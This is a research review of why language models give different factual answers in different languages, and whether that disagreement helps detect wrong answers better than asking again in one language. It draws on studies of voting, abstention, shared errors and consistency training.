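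Low temperatures allow a more direct test, because languages that differ only in scale should all give the same answer when there is almost no randomness. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked GLM-4.5-Air 383 ECLeKTic questions in 12 languages at a temperature of 0.1. The model was right in all 12 languages on 9 questions, wrong in all of them on 172, and right in only some on 202. Repeating the runs or changing the prompt slightly altered only about 1% to 2% of results. Translation and grading errors must account for some of the mixed results, and the most likely first token doesn't always lead to the most likely answer. Still, the model had mixed results on 202 of the 211 questions it got right in at least one language, which is hard to explain if its most likely answer was the same in every language.

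Answers can be unbiased on average even when the most likely answer is wrong. On the Kreeda Bharti question, the scattered years averaged almost exactly to the correct year, but the temperature-zero answer was wrong. The mathematical model treats years as labels with no distance between them, so only the most likely answer matters in it.

### Where the answer changes inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens, which shows what words each layer's internal state would produce if the model stopped there. They examined LLaMA2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven, and found that the internal states for the same question in different languages became very similar in the middle layers. In LLaMA2, the answer began to emerge around layer 12 of 32, usually in English, and the model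 started converting it into the question's language around layer 28.

Many errors appeared in this last step. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" as a leading candidate in its middle layers but answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Wang and colleagues replaced the last few layers with a linear calculation fitted to correct answers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM, or about 15% fewer errors for each model. Late failures that this method can repair therefore explain only a minority of errors. Both models are old and small, and LLaMA2's training data was about 90% English, so the proportions may be quite different in current models.

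The Ottawa example also shows that a model can have the right answer in its middle layers and still prefer a wrong one in a particular language. A biased answer therefore doesn't require missing knowledge, although Piratla and colleagues treat bias as a sign that knowledge failed to transfer.

Names cause some of the difficulty earlier in the process. When Piratla and colleagues kept names in their original spelling and translated the rest of the question, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy they had lost. Lack of exposure to the translated names doesn't fully explain this, since models correctly answered a question about the Indian site Pavagadh in almost every language, although its name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

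Bandarkar and colleagues used disagreement between languages to find the parts of a model involved in recalling a fact. The two models they studied are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. For each question, they looked for experts that were more active in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. They excluded experts that were active for many questions, then switched off the others they had found and asked the question again.

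Switching off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts, on average, made 48% of GLM-4.5-Air's correct answers wrong, and 35.5% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's. Switching off experts selected for a different question made only about 7% of correct answers wrong in either model, so most of the effect was specific to the fact being asked about. On 18% of the questions tested, GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer correctly in any language.

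These results suggest that a model often uses the same machinery to recall a fact in different languages, rather than storing a separate copy for each. It seems to activate that machinery better in some languages than in others. Bandarkar and colleagues note, however, that the experts may support some step in retrieval without storing the fact. The method works only on facts that a model recalls inconsistently, and was much less effective on facts it knew in more than 80% of languages.

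### Choosing among answers the model already has

Sometimes a model can produce both answers in either language, and the language of the question affects which one it gives. Manev tested this by asking Gemma 3 12B questions in English while telling it to answer from the perspective of someone from a German-, Spanish- or Bulgarian-speaking background. The questions were about facts on which its English answers differed from those in the other language. In eight of nine comparisons, the instruction moved the English answers closer to the other language's. In one set, the average Jensen–Shannon distance fell from 0.524 to 0.396 for German and from 0.583 to 0.490 for Bulgarian.

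Manev concludes that the inconsistency comes at least partly from how the model selects among answers it already knows, since an instruction in English can't supply facts that the model lacks. Most of the distance between the answers remained after the instruction, though some of it was probably sampling noise. Since the questions allowed several valid answers, the result shows that a model can change which true answer it gives, but it is weaker evidence about why a model would give a false one.

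Manev also changed the model's internal activations by adding a vector calculated from differences between its English and target-language answers. This moved the answers in the intended direction in eight of nine comparisons too, but it made the model's answers about other facts worse. In one test of ordinary facts, adding the Bulgarian vector worsened the results for 182 subjects and improved them for 36.

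Selection also matters when a model answers from documents. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models an English Wikipedia article and an article on the same subject in another language, then asked the same question in each language. When the English article lacked the fact, commercial models generally found it in the other article, whichever language the question was in. When the researchers inserted a conflicting version of the fact into the English article, the models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. Missing knowledge can't explain that change, because the models had the same two articles for both questions.

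When a model answers the same question several times in one language, the right answer may appear but not be the most common. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) compared majority voting in Japanese with a method that also counted answers from two other languages but could choose only among answers the model had given in Japanese. In two models, the method recovered 63% and 88% of the accuracy that majority voting had lost by choosing a wrong answer when the right one was among the samples.

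Other languages can also help a model find an answer. Diskind and colleagues found that reasoning in the question's own language before answering raised accuracy on transferred ECLeKTic facts by 6 percentage points. Letting the model consider where the fact came from and choose a language to reason in raised it by 15 points with the same compute. Accuracy reached 53.1% with this method, compared with 51.0% when the model was told the true source language. If the knowledge were locked in one language, telling the model which language would be hard to beat. The advantage over reasoning in the question's language suggests that the choice of language does more than reduce randomness.

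### What each cause means for uncertainty

If the model favours the same answer in every language but is less certain of it in the target language, disagreement between languages reflects that uncertainty. Asking the question repeatedly in the target language would reveal the same uncertainty, and the most common answer would be the best guess. The answer from the language in which the model is more certain is then more trustworthy.

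If the model can't retrieve the fact in the target language, it may guess, in which case its answers will vary and repeating the question will again reveal its uncertainty. Or it may settle on a wrong answer, as LLaMA2 did with Toronto, and repeat it with apparent confidence. Asking in a second language can then expose a problem that more samples in the first would miss. But the disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong, and consistency is no longer a reliable guide, because the model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

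If the model is choosing between valid answers, disagreement between languages may not be an error. For example, if it gives Boris Spassky's citizenship as "France" in one language and "Russia" in another, asking for every citizenship he held would be more useful than deciding which answer to trust. If the model is choosing between conflicting documents, disagreement is a reason to check the documents, even when the model's answer within each language never changes.

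Between-language divergence alone can't distinguish these cases. In the example where confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.50, with the remaining probability split equally among nine other answers, the divergence is about 0.15 bits, even though the most likely answer is the same in both languages and there is no bias. That is nearly as large as the 0.16 bits corresponding to Manev's average distance for occupations. Checking whether the most common answer is the same in each language distinguishes a loss of confidence from a change in the most likely answer, provided there are enough samples to identify that answer.

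## Does disagreement predict wrong answers better than asking again in one language?

Cross-lingual disagreement is worth measuring only if it identifies wrong answers better than asking the question the same number of times in one language. Very little research compares the two directly. Most studies test a related question, such as whether pooling answers from several languages raises accuracy, but pooling can raise accuracy without making it easier to tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

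### How to score a warning sign

One standard test of an uncertainty score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

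The other test is the risk–coverage curve, which plots the share of answers that are wrong (risk) against the share of questions the system answers (coverage) as the confidence threshold changes. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing methods at the same coverage. Otherwise, a system that answers 40% of questions may look safer than one that answers 80% only because it answers fewer hard ones.

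Uncertainty within one language predicts errors quite well. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), the entropy of Qwen2.5-14B's answers to multilingual exam questions averaged 0.41 when the model was right and 0.98 when it was wrong, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.33. If both distributions were normal, entropy would predict errors with an AUROC of about 0.86. They can't be exactly normal because entropy is never negative, so 0.86 is a rough estimate of the baseline that adding a second language has to improve on.

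Some languages have more room for improvement than others. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Among the half of its answers in which the model was most confident, 8% were wrong in English and 29% in Urdu. If comparing languages helps anyone, it probably helps people who ask in languages like Urdu.

### Abstaining when languages disagree

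The most direct attempt to turn disagreement into a decision is MKA, short for Multilingual Knowledge Abstention. Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, applied it to multiple-choice exam questions in five steps:

1. Translate the question and its options into a set of six languages.
2. Ask the model in each language, and translate its answers back into the language of the question.
3. Choose the answer whose spelling is, on average, most similar to the rest.
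4. Compute a confidence score, which is the average similarity in meaning between the chosen answer and the others. Similarities above 0.8 count one and a half times.
5. Give the answer if the confidence reaches a cutoff, and abstain if it doesn't.

Duwal ran five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 200 questions in each of six languages. Duwal tested three sets of languages to translate into, grouped by how much text is available in them. The table shows the best score any model achieved with and without MKA.

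| Language of the question | Best score without MKA | Best score with MKA |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.245 | 0.420 |
| English | 0.620 | 0.716 |
| Indonesian | 0.435 | 0.528 |
| Swahili | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Japanese | 0.515 | 0.455 |
| Yoruba | 0.390 | 0.294 |

Duwal suggests that poor machine translation explains the Yoruba result. The improvements in the first four rows are harder to interpret, because the two columns measure different things. Without MKA, the model had to answer every question, so its score is its accuracy. With MKA, the score is:

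(right answers given + wrong answers withheld) / all questions × coverage

This formula can reward abstention that is unrelated to doubt. If a model is right 10% of the time and abstains on a random 44% of questions, its score rises from 0.10 to 0.25. A model that is right 24.5% of the time and abstains perfectly, withholding all its wrong answers and no others, scores 1 × 0.245, the same as if it never abstained. Duwal acknowledges that the score is biased towards answering.

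The formula also limits how much of the improvement can come from abstention. A model with accuracy a scores highest by giving all its right answers and some wrong ones. If it answers a share w of all questions wrongly, its score is (1 − w)(a + w), which reaches a maximum of ((1 + a)/2)² when w = (1 − a)/2. For an accuracy of 0.62 the maximum is 0.66, but MKA scored 0.716 in English, so at least 69% of the answers it selected must have been right before any abstention. For Bengali the maximum is 0.39, and MKA scored 0.42. At least part of the gain in both languages therefore came from better answers, or from a program recognising more of them as right, rather than from abstention.

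The Bengali baseline looks suspiciously low. Each question has four options, so guessing should be right 25% of the time, yet all five models scored below that and one scored 5.5%. Formatting is probably a cause, since Duwal counted an answer as right only if its embedding was close enough to that of the correct option. The two Bengali scores also come from different models. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.420 with MKA and only 0.155 without it, while the 0.245 came from Qwen2.5 7B. Duwal also chose each model's cutoff from about fifty candidates using the same runs that produced the scores.

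Duwal didn't try asking six times in the original language, so the experiment couldn't answer the main question even with a better score and baseline. MKA shows that a system can use disagreement to decide when to abstain, but not that the disagreement has to come from different languages.

### Feedback in related languages

An older study, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), did hold the number of queries roughly constant. A model proposed an answer, wrote three paragraphs of feedback on it, and then used the feedback to decide whether the answer was true. If the model decided it wasn't, the system abstained. The researchers compared feedback in the question's own language, in English, in three random languages, and in the three languages most closely related to the question's own by measures such as ancestry, geography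 and grammar.

The table shows how often the system kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. The figures are averages over seven languages with little training data, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali.

| Language of the feedback | Aya-13B, exam | Aya-13B, common sense | GPT-4, exam | GPT-4, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 55.1% | 50.1% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| English | 59.9% | 52.7% | 61.7% | 42.1% |
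| Three random languages | 58.3% | 55.1% | 63.1% | 45.7% |
| Three related languages | 63.5% | 57.7% | 67.8% | 59.2% |

Feedback in related languages scored 6 to 11 percentage points higher than feedback in the question's own language in every column. Feedback in random languages helped much less, and in one column it lowered the score, so variety alone doesn't explain the result. With GPT-4, related-language feedback also scored higher than a conventional self-consistency check, which got 59.1% on the exam and 56.6% on common sense. But in languages with plenty of training data, the self-consistency check made the right decision on 75.9% of GPT-4's common-sense questions, compared with 72.2% for related-language feedback.

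Feedback differs from disagreement between answers because the model reads an argument before deciding. Still, when Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the sets of feedback, decisions were most accurate where the three paragraphs conflicted, and related languages produced the most conflict. This is some evidence that disagreement made the decisions more accurate. But both models are old, and 58% accuracy on a yes-or-no decision is not much better than guessing.

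### Does voting across languages beat voting in one?

If asking in other languages adds information that asking again in one language doesn't, a vote across languages should be right more often than a vote of the same size in one language. *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. With Gemma2-9B, the most common of ten English answers was right 88.0% of the time, while the most common of 11 answers, one in each language, was right 90.8% of the time.

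The difference is seven problems, and the multilingual vote used one more answer. Adding languages didn't always help. Accuracy peaked at 92.0% after 24 answers and stayed lower after that, even with 110.

Yu and colleagues also report that, for three models on a Chinese mathematics test, mixing Chinese and English answers gained 9.5, 6.5 and 6.0 points over whichever language was worse. Ten mixed answers gained 1.0, 2.8 and 0.8 points over ten answers in the better language, so most of the reported gain comes from avoiding the weaker language. Mixing might still be a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't know which language is better.

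In one of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, Gemma2-9B was about equally accurate in Chinese and English on MGSM, at 69.4% and 69.5% for single answers. Voting over ten answers raised accuracy to 75.2% in Chinese and 71.6% in English, and a vote mixing the two languages reached 77.6%, which suggests that the model makes somewhat different mistakes in each language. However, the English vote scored 88.0% in the 11-language experiment, with the same model and the same problems. The only explanation Yu and colleagues give is that a different function extracted the final answers. If the choice of function can change accuracy by 16 points, it could easily produce a difference of two or three points, such as the mixed vote's lead over the Chinese vote.

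### A right answer somewhere among the candidates

*Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the comparison needed, because it includes paraphrase as well as repetition. It compares sets of four answers to each question in GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each set came from repeating the English question, paraphrasing it in English, or asking it in professional translations into different languages. The table gives averages over many possible sets of four.

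| Model | Measure | Repeat | Paraphrase | Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | At least one answer right | 65.9% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Majority vote right | 53.6% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | At least one answer right | 66.4% | 68.7% | 70.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | Majority vote right | 49.8% | 51.6% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | At least one answer right | 74.3% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
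| R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | Majority vote right | 62.9% | 59.9% | 60.0% |

Translation always gave the best chance that at least one answer would be right, and with 17 answers its lead grew to nearly ten points. But neither voting nor having the model compare the answers and pick one turned this lead into higher accuracy.

Gao and colleagues conclude that multilingual reasoning has a high upper bound and that the difficulty is selecting the right answer. In multiple-choice tests, though, the upper bound is a poor measure of knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so four independent random guesses would include the right one 68% of the time, which is more than Qwen2.5-72B achieved when asked the same question repeatedly. The upper bound rises when answers vary more, and answers in different languages certainly vary more than repeated answers in one language.

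The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions, because whenever two answers differ, one must be right. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) asked a model to judge whether proposed answers were correct. Asking in several languages produced at least one right verdict more often than asking repeatedly in one language, but four coin tosses would include the right verdict 94% of the time. Their voting results are more informative. On two of six tests, multilingual voting with Qwen2.5-7B was right 49.0% and 50.4% of the time, about as often as guessing, while voting in one language was right 59.0% and 67.9% of the time. On the other four tests, multilingual voting was one or two points better.

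Fu and Lu's system collects a verdict and a reason in each of four languages. If the verdicts differ, the model sees the conflicting reasons and judges again, up to three times. On the two tests where voting failed, this raised accuracy from 58.6% to 63.4% and from 67.0% to 72.9%. Reconsidering in a single language reached only 60.7% and 68.8%, though probably with fewer queries. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved by about two to three points on the tests used for them. Disagreement may be more useful for prompting the model to reconsider than for choosing an answer by vote, because a vote gives equal weight to languages in which the model is weak.

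### Thirteen languages against thirteen repeats

The strongest evidence for changing language comes from Diskind and colleagues, who matched the number of attempts on short factual questions, where lucky guesses are much rarer. The model reasoned through each question either 13 times in the question's own language or once in each of 13 languages. On CLIKE, a set of facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested, majority voting answered 61.2% of questions correctly with the first method and 72.3% with the second. Cross-lingual methods were also more accurate at every level of token use when the researchers counted tokens instead of attempts.

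The benefit depended heavily on the language of the question. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 72.1% in Japanese and from 54.4% to 73.3% in Hebrew, but only from 70.0% to 74.1% in English. On ECLeKTic, a benchmark of facts documented in one language, accuracy on English questions fell from 53.9% to 50.8%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore come from using what the model can recall in English to answer questions asked in Japanese or Hebrew. On CLIKE, one attempt through English scored 66.2%, higher than 13 attempts in the question's own language.

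These accuracy measurements also allow a rough estimate of how often a wrong majority comes with at least one correct answer, which is closer to error detection. On CLIKE, when the majority of 13 same-language answers was wrong, at least one of the 13 was right about 38% of the time. When the answers came from 13 different languages, the figure was about 51%.

The calculation also requires knowing how often a right majority faces dissent, and that figure is missing. Suppose repetition produces dissent on 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, while changing language produces it on 50% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Changing language catches more errors, but as a yes-or-no flag its AUROC is 0.60, compared with 0.65 for repetition. Changing language should produce extra false alarms, because models are usually less accurate in some languages than in others. The published accuracy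 figures don't show whether those false alarms cancel out the benefit of catching more errors.

### Can most disagreement be variance if changing language helps?

If the variance account is right, asking again in the same language should reveal most of what asking in another language does. The 11-point advantage on CLIKE seems to contradict this, but less so when we look at the two benchmarks separately.

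| Method | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, reasoning in the question's language | 44.6% | 62.1% |
| Thirteen attempts in the question's language | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| One attempt in each of 13 languages | 54.0% | 72.3% |

(The ECLeKTic figures for 13 attempts come from a selection method that can favour an answer with only a few supporters. Those for CLIKE come from majority voting.)

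On ECLeKTic, repetition accounts for 6.0 of the 9.4 points gained by using 13 languages. This fits reasonably well with the estimate by Piratla's team that variance dominates on that benchmark. On CLIKE, repetition gained nothing. If the model's most likely answer were right in each language and random variation were producing the errors, 13 votes should have done better than one attempt. The result looks more like bias, with the model's most likely answer being wrong in the question's language and right in others. This is odd, because CLIKE's facts are documented in every language, and it suggests that access to a fact depends on more than whether training data in that language contained it.

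Changing language could still help somewhat when the number of attempts is small, because the most common answer in a small sample may not be the model's most likely answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30% in Japanese, the next most likely answer has 25%, and the rest is spread thinly over many others. The most common of 13 Japanese answers will be right only about 60% of the time. If the right answer has a probability of 70% in English, the most common of 13 English answers will almost always be right. The right answer is the most likely one in both languages, but it would take far more samples to identify it in Japanese.

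In this case, asking in English would give a better answer but not a better warning of error, because the 13 Japanese answers would already conflict with each other. Diskind's accuracy gains mix such cases with ones in which the model repeats the same wrong answer. The value of comparing languages as a warning depends on the share of errors that the model repeats within one language but not in another, and the published results don't give that share.

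Two other findings suggest that this share isn't negligible. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measured how consistently AI agents choose actions when given instructions in different languages. Lowering the temperature made agents much more consistent within a language but left agreement between languages essentially unchanged. If the most likely action were the same in every language, reducing the randomness should have increased that agreement. However, choosing an action differs from recalling a fact, and an agent often has several acceptable ways to proceed. In mathematics, *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* reports that answers remained more consistent within a language than across languages, even after training designed to improve consistency across languages.

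*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) provides counterevidence. It used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate the model's confidence in a fact. Probes trained only on English text scored 0.73 to 0.91 in French and 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that a model represents its confidence similarly across languages, at least for related ones, which would limit how much asking in a second language can add to the estimate.

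An experiment could settle much of this by taking perhaps 100 answers per language to the same questions and plotting the accuracy of the vote against the number of answers. If same-language accuracy keeps rising until it matches the multilingual result, Diskind's advantage came mostly from sample size. If it levels off below that result, the model is repeating wrong answers that can be corrected only by asking in another language.

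### Simpler ways to use a second language

Lower entropy in one language, a sign that the model favours its answer more strongly there, may not mean that language's answer is the one to trust. In *1+1>2*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to choose whether English or Chinese was better for each question given to Llama 2 7B. The classifiers used the entropy and perplexity (a related measure of how predictable a text is) of the question and the answer. Their accuracy never exceeded 60%, which the researchers describe as the level of random guessing.

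Huang and colleagues attribute this result to overconfidence, since a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Another possible reason is that token entropy isn't comparable between languages. It depends on how a language's text splits into tokens and how many ways there are to phrase the answer, neither of which has much to do with whether the model knows a fact. Semantic entropy would avoid some of this, so the result is a warning only about token entropy. The model tested was also very weak by current standards. By contrast, classifiers that read only the question could tell whether it concerned knowledge scarce in that language, with 95% accuracy in English and 87% in Chinese.

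A more recent study, *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026), evaluated nine methods of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages. For languages with little training data, leaving the question untranslated but telling the model to reason in English made the estimates substantially better and closed the gap with languages that have plenty of data. Alfarano and colleagues infer that models understand questions in low-data languages fairly well but have trouble generating text in them. Reasoning in English may also take less computation than comparing answers across languages.

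Cross-lingual disagreement therefore has to outperform repeated answers to the Urdu question with the reasoning in English, as well as repeated answers with the reasoning in Urdu. Token probabilities worked best for smaller models. For larger ones, the best method was to ask the model how confident it was, which takes hardly any extra computation.

### The missing comparison

No published test appears to report AUROC or risk–coverage curves comparing cross-lingual disagreement with both repetition and paraphrase using equal compute. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* has a suitable design but compares models instead of languages. It measures uncertainty from either ten answers by one model or two answers by each of five models, so neither measure has a larger sample.

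The equivalent for languages would compare ten answers to one wording, two answers to each of five paraphrases, and two answers in each of five languages. All three scores would have to apply to the same original answer. Otherwise a method that produces better answers could look like one that detects errors better, as happened with MKA. An average over languages could also hide the result that matters most to a particular user, since Diskind and colleagues found large gains for Japanese questions and small or no gains for English ones.

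## When does the signal mislead on factual questions?

Comparing a model's answers across languages misses errors that it makes in all of them, and raises false alarms when the answers differ but are all correct. Researchers have recently begun training models to give consistent answers across languages, which may make shared errors more common.

### Ten languages are not ten witnesses

When one model gives the same answer in ten languages, the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent witnesses, who are unlikely to make the same mistake separately. The model's answers come from the same weights and partly shared representations, and some of the training text in one language repeats or translates text in another. A misconception that is common on the web can therefore appear in all ten answers.

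A standard formula gives a sense of the cost. Score each language 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two languages. The average of n such scores is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. Correlated scores share some of their error, so the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large, where ρ is the correlation between any two scores. Ten languages whose errors correlate at 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent languages. Adding more languages hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. This is only a rough guide, because the formula applies to averages rather than unanimous answers and assumes that every pair of languages is equally correlated.

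### How often do two languages share an error?

*FIRMCORE* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on profiles of 2,805 pairs of companies, each in Chinese and in an English translation. The models had to say whether the profiles supported a business collaboration and, if so, how strong the opportunity was, what type it was and which company would supply the other. An answer counted as right only if all four parts were right. The table shows results for six models, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

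| Model | Right in both languages | Same wrong answer in both | Share of matching answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.8% | 21.5% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 54.6% | 25.0% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 49.7% | 26.2% | 35% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 35.6% | 26.1% | 42% |
| Gemma3-12B | 11.3% | 38.8% | 77% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 1.2% | 6.3% | 84% |

Llama3.2-3B shared the fewest errors between languages only because it gave two different wrong answers for 85% of the pairs. The other five models gave the same wrong answer in both languages for 21.5% to 38.8% of pairs.

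Comparing languages was still informative. Qwen3.6-27B's Chinese answer was right 72% of the time when the English answer matched it, and 25% of the time when it didn't. But the English answer repeated the mistake in 56% of the wrong Chinese answers, so disagreement flagged only the other 44%. The correlation between the model's errors in the two languages is 0.79, so answers in both languages provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent answers.

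These figures may overstate the problem for factual recall. The models were judging text in front of them, and most of them found opportunities too readily. Across all 17 models, 68% of judgements on Chinese pairs without an opportunity were wrong because the model reported one. That bias can easily affect answers in both languages, whereas a model may fail to recall a fact in only one. Some of the shared errors may also be defensible answers, since the first two human annotators gave the same complete label to only 69% of the pairs.

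### Errors that survive repetition

Repeating a question in one language can also miss consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if a model's zero-temperature answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested four models on trivia and science questions. Semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC on self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse.

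That collapse is largely due to how the researchers selected these errors. They chose errors on which the samples agreed, so semantic entropy was bound to be close to zero, and right answers could hardly have lower entropy. Results for methods that don't compare samples are more informative. Token probabilities scored 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors and 0.65 to 0.86 on the others. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors and 0.67 to 0.85 on the others.

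Self-consistent errors also matter more as models improve. On the science questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Repeating a question would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Asking in a second language might expose some of the errors a model repeats in one language. One model in the study repeatedly named aluminium as the lightest of the widely used structural metals, but the answer is magnesium. Tan and colleagues found the same claim on blogs and in informal articles, so asking in German would help only if German sources get it right more often. Another error was confusing a new moon with a full moon, which a model might well avoid in some languages. The study didn't ask its questions in other languages. Doing so would be an easy way to count the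 errors a model repeats in one language but not in another.

### Different answers, none of them wrong

The minimum age for buying alcohol varies by country. A model that gives it as 21 in English and 20 in Japanese is right about the United States and Japan, but a simple comparison would count the answers as a contradiction. Calendars and naming customs cause similar false alarms. Iran's revolution took place in 1979 in the Gregorian calendar and in 1357 in the Iranian one. Hungarian puts the family name first, so Viktor Orbán is written Orbán Viktor.

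Differences in form are easier to handle, because a program can convert dates and names to a standard form before comparing them. But some dates can't be converted from the year alone. The Iranian year 1357, for example, ran from March 1978 to March 1979, so it could correspond to either Gregorian year.

When the question leaves out something that affects the answer, the check can put it back. For the alcohol question, that means naming a country and asking again in each language. A model might give these answers:

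| Country named in the question | Asked in English | Asked in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 20 |
| United States | 21 | 21 |
| Japan | 20 | 20 |

The answer here depends on the country, not the language, so the original disagreement came from an incomplete question. If the model answered 20 when asked in Japanese about the United States, its answers in the two languages would conflict on a single fact, and one would have to be wrong.

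If a model's answers agree once a detail is added to the question, that doesn't show the first disagreement was harmless. The detail may have helped the model recall the fact, as it did when Goldman and colleagues named a fact's source language. If a model gives two founding years for an Indian sports organisation, and the right one in both languages once the question mentions India, the original disagreement was a real error. The grid avoids mistaking such an error for an incomplete question by naming more than one country, since the question was incomplete only if the correct answer changes with the country.

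Agreement across languages can also mislead when the correct answer depends on the country. If a model gave 21 as the legal drinking age in every language, its answers would be perfectly consistent but wrong for many people outside the United States. The language of a question doesn't always identify the country, either. Someone who asks in Spanish for the emergency number needs 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico.

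### Training a model to agree with itself

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, turned majority voting into a training method:

1. Translate each question into other languages, and sample several answers with reasoning in each.
2. Find the answer with the most votes across all the languages, whether or not it is right.
3. Pair a response that gives this answer with each response that gives a different one, translating the first into the language of the second.
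4. Train the model to prefer the majority response in each pair.

Llama3-8B's average accuracy on commonsense questions across six languages rose from 58.8% to 62.7%, and its average consistency score rose from 57.7% to 61.1%. Wang and colleagues want models to agree across languages only on questions whose answers don't depend on culture, but their method has no step that identifies those questions. If it were applied to the alcohol question, it would push the model's answer in every language towards whichever age won the vote.

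*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* applies a similar idea to mathematics through reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely when they earn a higher reward. The model translated the 1,000 English training problems itself and trained without an answer key. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of its share of the samples from all languages. An answer with 90% of the samples therefore gets −0.11 and one with 10% gets −2.30, even if the second is correct.

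The majority answer is right often enough for this to work. Average accuracy on the MGSM mathematics problems rose from 55.2% to 76.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. For the 7B model, rewarding agreement across languages added about 15 points, compared with 4.6 for rewarding agreement within each language. But following the majority can lower accuracy in a language that was doing better. In the smallest model, English accuracy fell from 52.4% to 50.3% while the average rose by 7.8 points.

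Accuracy and consistency rose in both studies, but neither study measured whether agreement separated right answers from wrong ones as well after training as before. It may do so less well, because the training method rewards a popular answer whether it is right or wrong, but this is an inference from the method.

Training can make a model more accurate and still let more mistakes pass a check for agreement across languages. In a hypothetical example, 60% of a model's answers are right before training, and its answers agree across languages on 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. After training, 75% are right, with agreement on 97% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Mistakes fall from 40% to 25% of all answers, but mistakes that pass the check rise from 12% to 20%. If agreement on wrong answers had stayed at 30%, that share would have fallen to 7.5%.

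The published results only hint at which case is more realistic. In CALM, consistency rose by about as much as accuracy, so the model may simply have been right in more languages. In the mathematics study, the entropy of the model's outputs fell steadily during training. For the smallest model, voting over 32 answers scored 4.7 points higher than using a single answer before training, but only 2.8 points higher afterwards, which suggests that its answers contained fewer errors that a vote could correct.

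Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only the training examples in which the majority answer was correct. This didn't make the models clearly more accurate than CALM, although it left less data to train on. A developer who tracks only accuracy might see no reason to remove the wrong majority answers, even though they train a model to repeat an error in every language. Measuring the AUROC of disagreement on the same questions before and after training would show how much they weaken the signal.

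### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activations may differ between right and wrong answers even when all its answers agree. Tan and colleagues tested this by training probes on those activations. The probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when tested on the kind of questions they had learned from, and 0.69 to 0.79 on a different set. They did better on other errors, but their scores on self-consistent errors were still well above chance, unlike semantic entropy's.

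A probe needs training examples with known right and wrong answers, which are scarce in most languages, so a probe trained in one language would be much more useful if it worked in others. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained one on French answers and tested it in five more languages. For Qwen3 8B on open-ended questions, it scored 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.80 in Russian, 0.70 in English and 0.64 in Japanese. A probe trained on Japanese answers would have scored about 0.87, so the information was there but the French probe didn't detect it. The model's token probabilities, which need no training, scored 0.81 in Japanese.

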